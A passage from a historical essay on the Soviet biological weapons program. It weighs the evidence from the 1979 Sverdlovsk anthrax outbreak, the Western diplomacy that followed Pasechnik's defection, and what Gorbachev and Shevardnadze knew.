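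A declaration that nobody may check carries little information, because an honest government and a cheating one will usually file the same thing. As a hypothetical example, suppose an observer thinks a country is equally likely to be complying or cheating. A complying country will declare that it has no weapons program. If 95 percent of cheating countries would declare the same, the declaration should lower the observer's estimate of cheating only from 50 percent to about 49 percent. If the risk of inspection meant that only 50 percent of cheating countries would file a false declaration, the estimate would fall to about 33 percent.

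The filings do not seem to have reassured the American government. In a February 1991 report to Congress, which Meselson quotes in an article from that year, President Bush said that the Soviet Union "has maintained an active offensive program since the 1930's". By then, though, the government also had Pasechnik's account.

In 1992 Russia filed Moscow's first declaration on past offensive programs, a new requirement set out in the annex on confidence-building measures in the United Nations' *Final Document* (1992). Russia admitted that there had been an offensive program, which no Soviet filing had done. But according to Smithson, it also said the program had never achieved anything of military significance, because its methods, equipment and materials were poor. Meanwhile, Russian diplomats went back to blaming contaminated meat for the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Smithson sees this as resistance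 by officials who opposed Yeltsin's order to disarm.

Russia revealed little by naming the institutes in Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo. Pasechnik had already described all three, and British and American experts had visited them in January 1991. The claim about military significance was much harder for outsiders to test, because it depended on what had happened at the Defense Ministry's own laboratories, which no Western expert had entered.

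Moscow made its fullest admission of that year in talks rather than on a declaration form. Deputy Foreign Minister Grigory Berdennikov said in September that activities banned by the convention had gone on from 1946 until March 1992, according to The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*. Russian officials had earlier denied American and British charges that the program was continuing. Even Berdennikov's dates understated how long the work had gone on, since the Red Army had opened its first biological research institutes after a secret decree of 1928.

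### Was the evidence missing, or did people misjudge it?

It can be argued that satellites and journals provided enough evidence and that analysts misread it. The argument is strong for Vozrozhdeniye, where analysts began with the right hypothesis, obtained photographs that largely fitted it, and ruled out every alternative they could think of, but then persuaded themselves to abandon it.

The judgments of the 1980s were also more accurate than MacEachin's remark suggests. The CIA's *Soviet Approach to CW/BW Arms Control* (1982) correctly found that Moscow posed in public as a champion of the chemical and biological treaties while in private it "carefully preserved and nurtured" its ability to use the weapons.

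The 1985 study came closer still. Its analysts described classified institutes across the country that would do the research and keep small "seed" cultures until the leadership wanted weapons. The institutes would then send the cultures to specially equipped plants in the civilian microbiological industry, which could switch to making agents within days or weeks. That is close to a description of Biopreparat, and a plant like Stepnogorsk fits it well. At least some people in Washington therefore suspected the civilian side before Pasechnik defected.

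However, the study does not show that satellites and journals were enough. Its analysts wrote that research was "reportedly" organized in this way, which implies that somebody had told them or that they had overheard it. Censors have blacked out the passages that might identify the source. Smithson thinks the estimates of the period would also have drawn on intercepted communications and human sources. The first clue about Vozrozhdeniye had also come from people, by way of the German files. The released parts of the study name no secret institutes and give no figure for how many people were involved. Its annex on Soviet biotechnology lists Ovchinnikov as the head of a council coordinating civilian research, without indicating that he had promoted the weapons program.

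Western governments were slow to accept that a program existed because of poor judgment. But they did not know its size, its purpose or the role of particular institutes mainly because neither photographs nor journals contained that information. Lexow and Hoptman had recognized this problem by 1965, when, after eight years of studying pictures of one island, they asked for new ways of collecting open information and for "more emphasis on covert penetration", which meant finding someone on the inside.

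## Why did early reports of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak settle nothing?

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a closed industrial city in the Urals, now Yekaterinburg. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence blamed an accident at a military laboratory, partly because human sources said so. The Americans were right about the accident, but the argument lasted into the 1990s. Most of their sources were repeating secondhand accounts, and much of what they described would also have happened in an outbreak caused by meat.

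Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock. People can catch it through the skin while handling an infected animal, by eating its meat, or by breathing in spores, the hardy resting form of the bacterium. The dispute was largely about whether the dead had eaten the bacterium or inhaled it.

### Rumors and a second look at the photographs

A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with ties to Soviet émigrés printed the first rumor of the outbreak in October 1979. It mentioned a major germ accident somewhere in Russia and thousands of deaths but gave no details, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The same month, the CIA reported an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths in Sverdlovsk that May. The agency treated a biological weapons accident as only one possible explanation and found too little evidence to accuse Moscow of violating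 the Biological Weapons Convention.

In January 1980 the Frankfurt paper *Possev* published a much fuller anonymous account. It correctly placed the outbreak in Sverdlovsk in April, blamed a cloud of bacteria from an explosion at a military facility, and estimated about a thousand deaths. Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, notes that the writer was piecing together rumors that had grown more detailed over time. But the account was less accurate about the death toll than the émigré's, whose figure of 40 to 60 was much closer to the truth.

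American analysts did know from the rumors where and when to look. They went back to satellite photographs and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979 and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, the military base that housed the laboratory. They also learned that the Soviet defense minister had visited the city. This was good evidence of a serious emergency, but the photographs could not show how people had caught the disease.

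By mid-March 1980 the American agencies had nonetheless concluded, in the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, that the disease was "probably pulmonary anthrax", the inhaled form, and that an accident at the military facility had caused it. They inferred from the nature of the accident and the number of victims that the facility had held more of the agent than any peaceful purpose required. The State Department agreed that the accident pointed to biological warfare stocks but saw too little evidence to conclude that the facility was currently producing weapons.

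The assessment treats the sources as more credible because they agreed on the time and place and got technical details right. But people who have all heard the same rumor will also agree. Censors have blacked out the words that would identify the sources, so outsiders cannot tell how independent the sources were.

One source was a physician who had been in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and later emigrated to Israel. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who reviewed the evidence for the CIA, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* that the physician had friends in the local medical community but had not treated any of the patients. Two dentists passed on what doctors they knew had told them. In 1982, another account attributed the outbreak to an explosion at a chemical factory.

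### A cover story that fitted the same evidence

In mid-March 1980 the US embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet government to explain the outbreak. The Soviet Foreign Ministry replied within days that people had eaten infected meat that private sellers had sold illegally. By then White House officials had leaked the accusation, and a State Department spokesman had spoken publicly of "disturbing indications" of a treaty violation, as reported in Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?*.

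The meat story was plausible because anthrax was common among livestock in the Sverdlovsk region. A Soviet publication had counted 35 outbreaks there between 1956 and 1968. Soviet doctors gave Meselson a detailed version of the story in Moscow in 1986 and presented it to American audiences in April 1988. They said that a plant at Aramil, near the city, had failed to sterilize a 29-ton batch of bone meal sold as animal feed, and that private owners had then slaughtered their sick animals and sold the meat. By the doctors' count, 96 people fell ill and 64 died.

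The doctors' account also explained what the satellites had photographed. They said that the roadblocks were there to keep uninspected meat out of the city and that workers had disinfected contaminated surfaces. Nearly a third of the supposed intestinal cases were among workers at one ceramics factory, and the doctors said the factory had sold meat from an infected carcass. The evidence that seemed to support an accident therefore did little to rule out contaminated meat as the cause.

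The doctors had far better access than any émigré, since they had gone to Sverdlovsk in 1979 to deal with the outbreak. They showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines and said there was no evidence of inhaled anthrax. That claim was false, though it is not clear that all of them knew it. One of them, Olga Yampolskaya, later co-wrote the scientific paper that refuted the meat story. People with direct knowledge are useful witnesses only if they are willing and able to say what they know.

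### Why Meselson doubted the American version

In early 1980, Julian Hoptman of the CIA, co-author of the 1965 article on Vozrozhdeniye Island, asked Meselson to help assess the case. According to the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Correspondence*, Meselson believes he saw everything Hoptman saw, including the reports from human sources. Those reports did not impress him, because many were second-hand.

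He also had a medical objection. According to textbooks, inhaled anthrax appeared within about a week, but new cases had continued for six weeks. He told PBS that a cloud of spores passes by once, whereas a family may keep meat in the refrigerator and eat it weeks later. American analysts had noticed the same problem and proposed that the early victims had inhaled spores and that some later ones had eaten meat from cattle the cloud had contaminated. Both sides were relying on a mistaken belief about how quickly inhaled anthrax develops.

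Donald Ellis, an American physicist, had worked in Sverdlovsk that spring, with his family there, and had noticed nothing unusual. This strengthened Meselson's doubts, but it should not have counted for much, because Ellis, like the émigrés, had been close to the events without having access to them. He was there from mid-April to mid-May, and by the Soviet doctors' own figures about three-quarters of the patients had entered hospital by April 15. Most of the city's 1.2 million people were also nowhere near the outbreak.

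The same agencies had made the "yellow rain" charge, which Meselson helped to discredit. That gave him a reason to demand better evidence about Sverdlovsk, though it did not make the meat story more likely.

Meselson even had an important clue. A Soviet veterinary journal had named villages where livestock died, and he saw on a map that four of them lay in a straight line. He told Statecraft he had thought a highway might explain the line.

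Other scientists shared his doubts. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg visited Moscow with a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences in October 1986. Lederberg (1986), in *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979, and Soviet Compliance*, called the émigrés' testimony "for the most part hearsay" and the Soviet account "very likely to be true". He was right that the testimony was weak, but that did not show it was false. He still thought the United States should keep pressing Moscow about secret military work on biological weapons, but stop citing the epidemic as important evidence of it.

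Meselson went further in public. In a 1988 article he called the Soviet account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks and wrote that more Soviet documentation might remove any reasonable doubt that this one was natural. In May 1989 he told the Senate that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. Decades later he told Statecraft that he had only been relaying what the Russians said and held no strong belief either way. The 1988 article does not support this, because it calls the account plausible in his own voice. But he said throughout that someone needed to go to Sverdlovsk and investigate.

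Meselson took about a decade to get to Sverdlovsk. In 1983 a Soviet official seemed open to a visit, and a senior CIA officer gave Meselson the laboratory's coordinates so that his hosts could not take him to the wrong site. Then the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and the official withdrew his support. By Meselson's account, the coordinates still proved useful, because the Soviet government had to include the laboratory's location in its confidence-building declarations and the Defense Ministry would not tell the Foreign Ministry where it was. Nikita Smidovich, the diplomat who had doubted Alibek's pesticide story, asked Meselson for the location, and Meselson told him.

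### What the field studies found

Meselson's team got into Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, ordered an inquiry in late 1991, and the adviser in charge of it helped the team get access. The team worked in the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. Shortly before the first visit, a newspaper quoted Yeltsin as saying that military work had caused the outbreak, but he gave no evidence.

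The KGB had confiscated the hospital records. For *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) pieced together the missing information from other sources. They obtained a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn up from KGB records to compensate the families, and compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. Jeanne Guillemin, a medical anthropologist, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead and with nine survivors or their relatives, mainly to find out where each victim had been before falling ill.

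The team identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. For 66 of the 77, they knew both the home and the workplace, so they could map where each had probably been during the day in the week of April 2. Sixty of the mapped locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other six patients had jobs that could have taken them into the strip, such as driving a truck.

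Five of the victims helped to establish the date of exposure. They lived and normally worked elsewhere but had attended classes for military reservists at Compound 32, an army base next to the laboratory. The classes began on Monday, April 2, and the men went home every evening, so they probably inhaled the spores in the daytime that week.

The team then compared the strip with wind records from the city's airport. Between the start of the classes and the first known illness on April 4, the wind blew along the strip only on Monday, April 2, when it did so for most of the day. It seldom blew that way during the rest of the month. The line also continued into the countryside through six villages where livestock had died, the farthest 50 kilometers from the laboratory. Contaminated meat would not explain why the victims lined up with the wind on that day.

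The livestock records weakened another argument for the meat story, that animals had died before people did. Soviet doctors had dated the first animal case to March 29, but the earliest animal deaths for which the team found a documented diagnosis were on April 5, a day after the first recorded human illness.

Tissue that Russian pathologists had preserved since 1979 showed damage between the lungs characteristic of inhaled anthrax. Inhaled anthrax may also explain the intestinal damage in the Soviet photographs, because the bacteria can spread through the blood. *The sepsis model*, a review of how inhaled anthrax kills, describes samples from 41 of the victims in which bacteria had spread this way to most organs.

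The cases that appeared weeks later turned out to be compatible with a single cloud. Meselson and colleagues calculated that the longest incubation period among those who died was 43 days. Research published before the outbreak had already answered Meselson's medical objection, since experiments on monkeys had shown as early as the 1950s that spores could survive in the lungs for many weeks.

The early reports were right about the cause and roughly right about the date, but wrong about the scale. As late as 1986, the Defense Intelligence Agency was repeating reports of hundreds of deaths and perhaps 1,000 or more cases. It also described total military control within two weeks, whereas the field team found that the armed forces had played little or no part in the medical response. The Soviet account was false about the cause, but its figure of 64 deaths was close to the team's 66. Judging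 the two accounts by their casualty figures would therefore have favored the wrong one. The patients' whereabouts, the preserved tissue and the wind records settled the question, but outsiders could not combine this evidence until Russia let them in.

### What remains in dispute

The death toll is still uncertain. Meselson and colleagues thought the government's list might include most or all of the dead, but *The sepsis model* cites a later analysis that estimated about 250 cases and 100 deaths. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* treats the true number as unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most hospital records. No one has explained why the field team found no victims younger than 24.

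Experts disagree much more about how much anthrax escaped. Meselson and colleagues estimated that it was between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up to 10 kilograms, at least 10,000 times as much. William Patrick, a veteran of the former American biological weapons program, said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figures. Any estimate depends on how easily people catch the disease by breathing in spores, and there is little human evidence on that.

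The amount released mattered because it was a clue to what the laboratory was doing. A very small release could have come from permitted research on vaccines or other defenses, while a release of several kilograms would be hard to explain without large-scale production. But even if Meselson's low estimate is correct, it does not show that the work was defensive, since a large weapons plant can have a small leak. The 1994 paper says that what was happening at Compound 19 "remains to be learned".

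Russian officers continued to deny that the laboratory was responsible. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev said that it had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines, and that his own computer analysis pointed to sabotage. He also said that nobody on the base had fallen ill, although the Russian government's own list of the dead included five residents of Compound 19. He argued that a single release would have killed all its victims within two or three days. This was a version of the mistake about incubation that had misled Meselson.

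Insiders provided the evidence that the work was offensive. Alibek said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. According to the National Security Archive, people involved in the Soviet program later said that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in a vent serving the production plant. Meselson told Statecraft that he did not know whether the filter story was true, and his map of the victims could not confirm it.

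## What did governments do with what the defectors told them?

British and American officials had Pasechnik's account of the Soviet program from the end of 1989. For two years they pursued it almost entirely in private with the Soviet government, which kept denying the program until the Soviet Union dissolved.

### A private protest

Pasechnik had been in Britain for about five weeks when President Bush met Gorbachev at Malta on December 2 and 3, 1989. Bush did not raise the reports of a biological weapons program, according to Hoffman. The Berlin Wall had fallen three weeks earlier, and the two leaders had the future of Germany to discuss. It was also early to confront the Soviets, since British officials would go on questioning Pasechnik for months.

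On May 14, 1990, the British ambassador, Sir Rodric Braithwaite, and the American ambassador, Jack Matlock, made the formal protest to Shevardnadze's first deputy, Alexander Bessmertnykh. They told him that they had information about a large secret biological weapons program and that their governments wanted to settle the matter without public discussion. The May date is supported by Bessmertnykh's notes of the meeting, which are better evidence than Leitenberg's account, which puts the protest in mid-March.

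Three days later, Secretary of State James Baker handed Shevardnadze a short paper on what the Americans knew. They were in a limousine with only two interpreters, on their way to the monastery at Zagorsk, a town that also housed the Soviet military's virology center. Bush spoke to Gorbachev about the program privately at Camp David on June 2, and Baker gave Shevardnadze a second paper in July. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen such approaches between May 1990 and July 1991, by officials from the ambassadors up to Bush and Margaret Thatcher. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze denied that the program existed, and it continued.

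American officials continued to tell Congress, as they had for years, that the Soviet Union had an offensive program. But secrecy kept the public and most other members of the BWC from knowing that the director of a Soviet institute had described it from the inside.

### The first visits

The private pressure led Gorbachev to agree in 1990 that British and American experts could visit Biopreparat sites together. Negotiators then spent months settling which sites the team would see, how long it could stay, what it could record and which vaccinations its members needed. Meanwhile, the institutes cleaned up and prepared their cover stories.

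The team visited four institutes in January 1991, under what Davis, in *Nuclear Blindness*, calls "a cloak of secrecy". Three were the institutes at Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo that Pasechnik had described, and the fourth was an immunology institute at Chekhov, near Moscow. The British and Americans had picked places he knew well so they could compare what they saw and heard with what he had told them.

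The hosts had explanations ready, but some did not fit the buildings well. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and argued with them over access to a chamber built for explosive tests. In Leningrad, officials said that similar chambers were for agricultural projects and that some milling machines were for grinding salt. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted doing smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them.

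None of this was conclusive, because almost any piece of equipment can have an innocent use. But an explosion chamber is hard to explain in an institute that supposedly makes medicines, and Pasechnik had already given the visitors a more convincing explanation than their hosts did. Hoffman writes that the visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived.

Gorbachev had asked for nothing in return for his invitation, but by late 1990 Soviet negotiators expected to make visits of their own, although the British objected. This led to the December 1991 tour of American sites, which convinced Alibek that the United States had no program. Officially, the Soviets concluded that the Americans had kept one in reserve, which gave Moscow a counter-accusation.

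### Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral Statement

At the end of 1991, American officials gave a CIA memorandum on the program to Andrei Kozyrev, the foreign minister of the new Russian government. Early in 1992, Boris Yeltsin privately told the British and American governments that the Soviet leadership had lied to them. Under American pressure, he also publicly acknowledged the program, and on April 11 he decreed that it must end.

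Yeltsin's admission was more useful than his decree. Leitenberg writes that Yeltsin promised Bush and the British prime minister to dismiss the military officials who had run the program, but left them in their posts. The same officials had advised him in January to continue it. Leitenberg attributes the failure to dismiss them to Yeltsin's lack of interest, though Yeltsin complained that officials were stonewalling his deputies and that he could not find out what was going on. Under either explanation, Yeltsin's assurances were poor evidence of what the laboratories were doing.

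More information from defectors led the British and American governments to protest again in August 1992. Officials from Britain, the United States and Russia met in Moscow on September 10 and 11, and on September 14 their governments issued the Trilateral Statement. In it, Russia said it had stopped offensive research, dismantled production lines and closed test facilities. It agreed to let British and American experts visit any non-military biological site at any time, as long as they respected commercial secrets. Leitenberg writes that Russia also committed to opening the Defense Ministry's laboratories. But the governments never finished negotiating the procedures for visits to military sites.

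The first step was an inquiry that Yeltsin had ordered into Pasechnik's old institute. A commission of senior Russian academics met there in November 1992, with British and American observers. The observers ended up asking the questions while the Russians watched. The commission found nothing improper in the institute's current work, but the observers thought the inquiry superficial and were troubled by some of the work continuing there.

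British and American teams then visited a veterinary institute at Pokrov and a plant at Berdsk in October 1993, and a plant at Omutninsk and Obolensk again in January 1994. At the three new sites they found signs of weapons work since 1975, including large production areas in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons. This was good evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, but much weaker evidence about what Russia was doing in 1993, because production halls remain after a program ends.

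The teams also argued with the Russians about what counted as a site. Other suspect organizations shared the locations at Berdsk and Omutninsk, and the Russians would open those organizations to the teams only if the teams gave up one of the four sites they were entitled to see.

### How the visits ended

Russian experts made their return visits in February and March 1994, to two Pfizer plants, a US government animal disease center and a British vaccine company. One of the Pfizer plants, at Vigo in Indiana, had been built to make anthrax in the Second World War, and its remaining equipment clearly dated from the 1940s. Pfizer, worried about its trade secrets, let the Russians in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. The American drug industry remembered the episode, and its hostility contributed to the US decision in 2001 to reject a draft agreement on verifying the BWC.

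Reciprocity suited Moscow because it moved attention from Russia's laboratories to everyone's. London and Washington wanted something like a challenge inspection, in which the accuser visits and questions the accused, but they got an exchange in which each side could make accusations. Without reciprocity, they might not have had any visits. Soviet officials had to persuade the directors of secret institutes to admit foreigners, and the promise of a return trip probably helped.

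Access to the military laboratories was harder to negotiate. Russia would not discuss opening them without agreed definitions, a two-day limit on visits and a purpose that both sides had approved in advance. It also asked for access to American military medical laboratories in other countries. In April 1994 the British and Americans gave the Russians a confidential account of their own former weapons programs. In its presentation that October, Russia disclosed far less than they had expected.

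The last formal meeting took place in 1995. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, who did not reply. No Western expert had entered the Defense Ministry's biological weapons laboratories under the agreement.

### Why London and Washington kept quiet

Publicity could have endangered people. Pasechnik had left his wife and children behind in the Soviet Union, and other sources may still have been working there. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this a "disclosure dilemma". A government has information that would help enforce an agreement, but releasing it would let others adapt in harmful ways, for example by arresting a source or moving a site they now know a satellite is watching. The United States faced this dilemma in 1962 over its photographs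 of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Publishing them won it a great deal of support, but the CIA complained in a memo the next year that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

The need to protect sources explains only part of the silence about Pasechnik. His employers already knew he had gone, and had begun to destroy evidence before anyone in the West protested. Carnegie and Carson themselves point out that disclosure does little harm when the other side already knows about the source. The ambassadors also took their accusation directly to Moscow and kept the details from almost everyone else, which a government that mainly wanted to hide its knowledge from Moscow would not have done.

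Concern for Gorbachev explains the choice better. In 1990 and 1991 he faced food shortages, independence movements in the Baltic republics and Yeltsin's bid for power, and he relied increasingly on hard-liners. Western leaders did not want to weaken him further, and they later treated Yeltsin with the same care. They were also negotiating with Gorbachev over German reunification, nuclear missiles and conventional forces in Europe, and a public scandal over germ weapons could have damaged those talks.

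Governments may also keep quiet because exposing a violation can harm the treaty itself. Carnegie and Carson make this argument in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* with a model of three states. The first state decides whether to break a rule. Only the second, the enforcer, can see whether it does. The enforcer knows how severely it can punish a violation and chooses whether to reveal it. If the enforcer reveals it, the violator can either return to compliance and escape punishment or continue and be punished. The third state, which knows only what the enforcer has revealed, then decides whether to break the rule too. It might do so because the violation threatens it, or because it concludes that cheating is common and carries little shame. The model predicts that the enforcer will hide a violation if it is unlikely to get the violator to comply and expects exposure to lead others to cheat. Otherwise,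 it will reveal the violation.

Carnegie and Carson found this pattern in declassified American records on nuclear weapons programs. It fits the Soviet biological case less clearly. Private approaches failed repeatedly, which did suggest that the program would be hard to stop. But Hoffman and Leitenberg stress Gorbachev's troubles, not any fear that other BWC members would start their own programs.

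The BWC also had no body that could examine the evidence in confidence. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) found that governments shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, once it became better at keeping secrets. A formal complaint under the BWC would have gone to the UN Security Council, where Soviet diplomats could have read the evidence.

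### Was it the right choice?

Quiet diplomacy got foreign experts into four secret institutes while the Soviet Union still existed, which years of public accusation had failed to do. It also gave Gorbachev a chance to end the program without humiliation, and it did not stop him from signing major treaties on conventional forces and nuclear missiles. After the visits, Yeltsin would have found it much harder to repeat the old denials.

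However, Gorbachev did not take that chance. His denials did him little harm because few people heard them, and Russia later said that the prohibited work had continued until March 1992. The months spent negotiating the first visits gave the institutes time to prepare. When BWC members agreed in September 1991 to declare their past offensive programs, most of them did not know what Pasechnik had said about the Soviet Union, which had helped draft the treaty. Soviet journalists and legislators had recently become much freer to question their government, but they could not ask about a program they had not heard of.

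The case for silence was strong at Malta, when the debriefing had barely begun. It was much weaker after August 1990, when Shevardnadze answered two American papers with a flat denial. But publicity might not have opened the military laboratories either. When Britain and the United States openly challenged Russia in 1993, Yeltsin had already confessed, and the Defense Ministry still kept the laboratories closed.

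### Where the dispute stands

The United States still accuses Russia of violating the BWC. In its yearly review of arms control agreements, the State Department (2025) concluded that Russia has an offensive biological weapons program, and that it "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. The department made similar findings in 2005, as Arms Control Today reported, and in 2021.

The public evidence does not fully support the department's conclusion. The department points to Russia's secrecy, its incomplete declarations and the renovation, still under way in 2024, of a Defense Ministry institute at Sergiyev Posad. The institute is the virology center that was in the town, then called Zagorsk, when Baker and Shevardnadze went sightseeing there. But the department wrote only that such modernization "could support" an offensive program. It also asserted, without publishing evidence, that Russia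 can produce and use biological weapons. Its judgment may rest on good secret intelligence, as some of the American charges of the 1980s did, but outsiders cannot check it.

The two governments did not discuss the matter in 2024. That year the United States imposed sanctions on Russian government bodies and companies that it linked to chemical and biological weapons.

Russia denies the charge. When an earlier American report accused it of continuing an offensive program, its Foreign Ministry replied the next day that Russia strictly observed the BWC, according to RFE/RL. Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials have also contradicted Yeltsin's admission. Zilinskas writes that they now describe even the Soviet program as purely defensive.

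Russian officials also make accusations of their own. In May 2026, Russia's ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, accused Germany of running a military biological program in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* treats Germany's failure to file its yearly declaration in 2026 as support for the charge. In June, Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev said that newly declassified American documents showed laboratories in Ukraine studying plague, anthrax and other dangerous diseases, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The missing declaration is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show a weapons program, and neither does the laboratory work, since public health laboratories study the same diseases.

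Outsiders still struggle to learn what happens in Russian laboratories, even civilian ones. In the autumn of 2026, a 28-year-old researcher at a plague institute in Irkutsk died of an infection. Officials ruled out pneumonic plague but had not named the cause nearly two weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery* (2026). The US government complained that Russia was neglecting its international health obligations by withholding details. Those obligations are separate from the BWC, and a laboratory infection is not evidence of weapons work.

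Someone who had worked in the military laboratories could tell outsiders much more, but would risk prosecution. According to the State Department, Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the former Soviet program.

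## Did Gorbachev and Shevardnadze know of the biological program?

By mid-May 1990, Gorbachev knew that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons program, and Shevardnadze almost certainly did too. Both denied it to Western leaders afterward. Gorbachev had very probably known since late 1986. It is much less certain how much either man knew about the program's size, because the officials who briefed them also misled them.

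People who argue about whether Gorbachev and Shevardnadze knew of the program often mean different things by "know". A leader can know that a program exists without knowing how large it is or that it breaks a treaty. He can wrongly believe that his generals have shut it down. He can also find out late, after years of approving false statements in good faith.

### Katayev's files

The best evidence comes from the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a missile designer who joined the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee in 1974 and later worked on Gorbachev's presidential staff. He kept detailed notebooks and thousands of pages of official memos. The Hoover Institution at Stanford acquired them in 2002, the year after he died (Porfirenko 2007, *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers*). In 2010 the National Security Archive posted translations of eight documents on biological weapons,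 with a commentary by Hoffman.

Officials wrote these documents at the time, for each other, and did not expect foreigners to read them, so they are better evidence than anyone's memoirs. But they are all from Katayev's collection, and he was not a neutral observer. In January 1990 he and another staff member complained that a deputy foreign minister had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons.

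The Central Committee documents that Leitenberg used run only from 1986 to 1992, so they cannot settle what anyone told Gorbachev when he came to power in 1985. The officials also used a euphemism for the biological program, "Special Problems". In the Hoover catalog, Porfirenko lists a report to Gorbachev of May 15, 1990 as being about chemical weapons, but it is probably a letter about biological weapons that Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent him that day.

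### What Gorbachev could have learned before 1990

Gorbachev inherited a system in which a leader could easily remain ignorant. Zilinskas writes that Leonid Brezhnev's Politburo left military matters, including weapons purchases, to the Defense Ministry. The biological program had a higher classification than even the nuclear one, and very few civilians had clearance for it when it began. Military intelligence also gave greatly exaggerated figures on American forces to the General Staff, which used them to get money from the Politburo.

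Gorbachev paid more attention to weapons than Brezhnev had. Soon after taking office, he turned down a huge plan for a Soviet version of Reagan's missile defense program, according to *Book Discussion*, the Wilson Center's account of a 2009 talk by Hoffman. Since he was willing to overrule the military on missile defense, he could have asked about other weapons programs.

Leitenberg reports that by November 1986 the Politburo was discussing a proposal to destroy the stockpiled biological weapons and keep the rest of the program. Negotiators in Geneva were working on a chemical weapons ban at the time, and Soviet leaders expected it to bring foreign inspectors into the country. They set a deadline of about 18 months for destroying the weapons, but the Defense Ministry and Biopreparat kept getting extensions, and destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989.

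This is the best evidence that Gorbachev knew early. He led the Politburo, and its members could hardly have planned to destroy a whole class of weapons without him. The proposal also suggests that they knew the stocks were illegal, since they would otherwise have had little reason to destroy them before inspectors came. However, Leitenberg does not quote anything Gorbachev said in these discussions. Gorbachev may have believed that destroying the stocks would end the illegal part of the program and leave only research, though the institutes were developing weapons.

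Alibek went further and said that Gorbachev had signed a five-year plan for the program. If so, Gorbachev funded the program's growth rather than merely tolerating it. The claim is hard to check, and sources disagree about the date. The blogger Milan's *Nixon and Gorbachev* dates the plan's launch to December 1987, which would be odd because the regular Soviet five-year plan ran from 1986 to 1990. Alibek moved to Moscow in 1987, so he may have first seen the plan that December, but this is a guess.

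None of the eight translated documents is a plan signed by Gorbachev. In the memoir, Alibek and Handelman describe the last plan as one that Biopreparat received from the Military-Industrial Commission, so Alibek may have known of Gorbachev's part in it only secondhand. Even a signed plan would not show how closely Gorbachev had read it. Alibek's claim fits the Politburo discussions well, but without the document it adds little to them.

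By the summer of 1989, top officials were discussing the weapons openly. According to Katayev's notes, reproduced in Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2011), Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, told a Politburo commission on July 27 that biological weapons were the poor man's atom bomb. He compared the costs of different weapons, and biological ones were by far the cheapest. Nobody who heard this could have thought that Biopreparat only made vaccines. The notes do not show that Gorbachev or Shevardnadze attended, though the Foreign Ministry was one of the five bodies in the working group that prepared arms control questions for the commission.

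### The Foreign Ministry tries to say a little more

Pasechnik's defection in October 1989 made Soviet officials expect awkward questions. An internal memorandum of December 19 recorded a high-level decision to keep blaming the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on natural causes, but it also hinted that the military compound there might have been involved.

On January 5, 1990, Shevardnadze's ministry sent 15 people a draft resolution that would have loosened the official line slightly. Under the draft, Soviet diplomats would tell the West that the outbreak was under investigation, and the two sides might exchange some information about biological weapons.

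Dmitri Yazov, the defense minister, objected five days later. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound. He also opposed any exchange of information with the Americans, because it would contradict the Soviet Union's repeated claims that it had never had biological weapons. Honest information could contradict those claims only if they were false.

The next day Viktor Karpov, Shevardnadze's deputy, withdrew the passage and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Karpov later told Alibek that he knew Moscow's denials were untrue.

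The dispute shows that senior Foreign Ministry officials knew there was something to hide. It is weaker evidence about Shevardnadze himself, because Karpov signed the retreat and ministers do not read everything their deputies circulate. But the proposal would have changed the Soviet position on a notorious accusation, and Karpov would have taken a considerable risk by sending it to 15 senior officials without telling his minister. Shevardnadze probably knew by then that the official position was false, even if he could not have described the program.

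### Zaikov's letter

The evidence is much stronger from May 1990. On May 15, the day after the British and American ambassadors made their formal protest, Zaikov sent Gorbachev and Shevardnadze his letter about the program, which Gorbachev had asked for.

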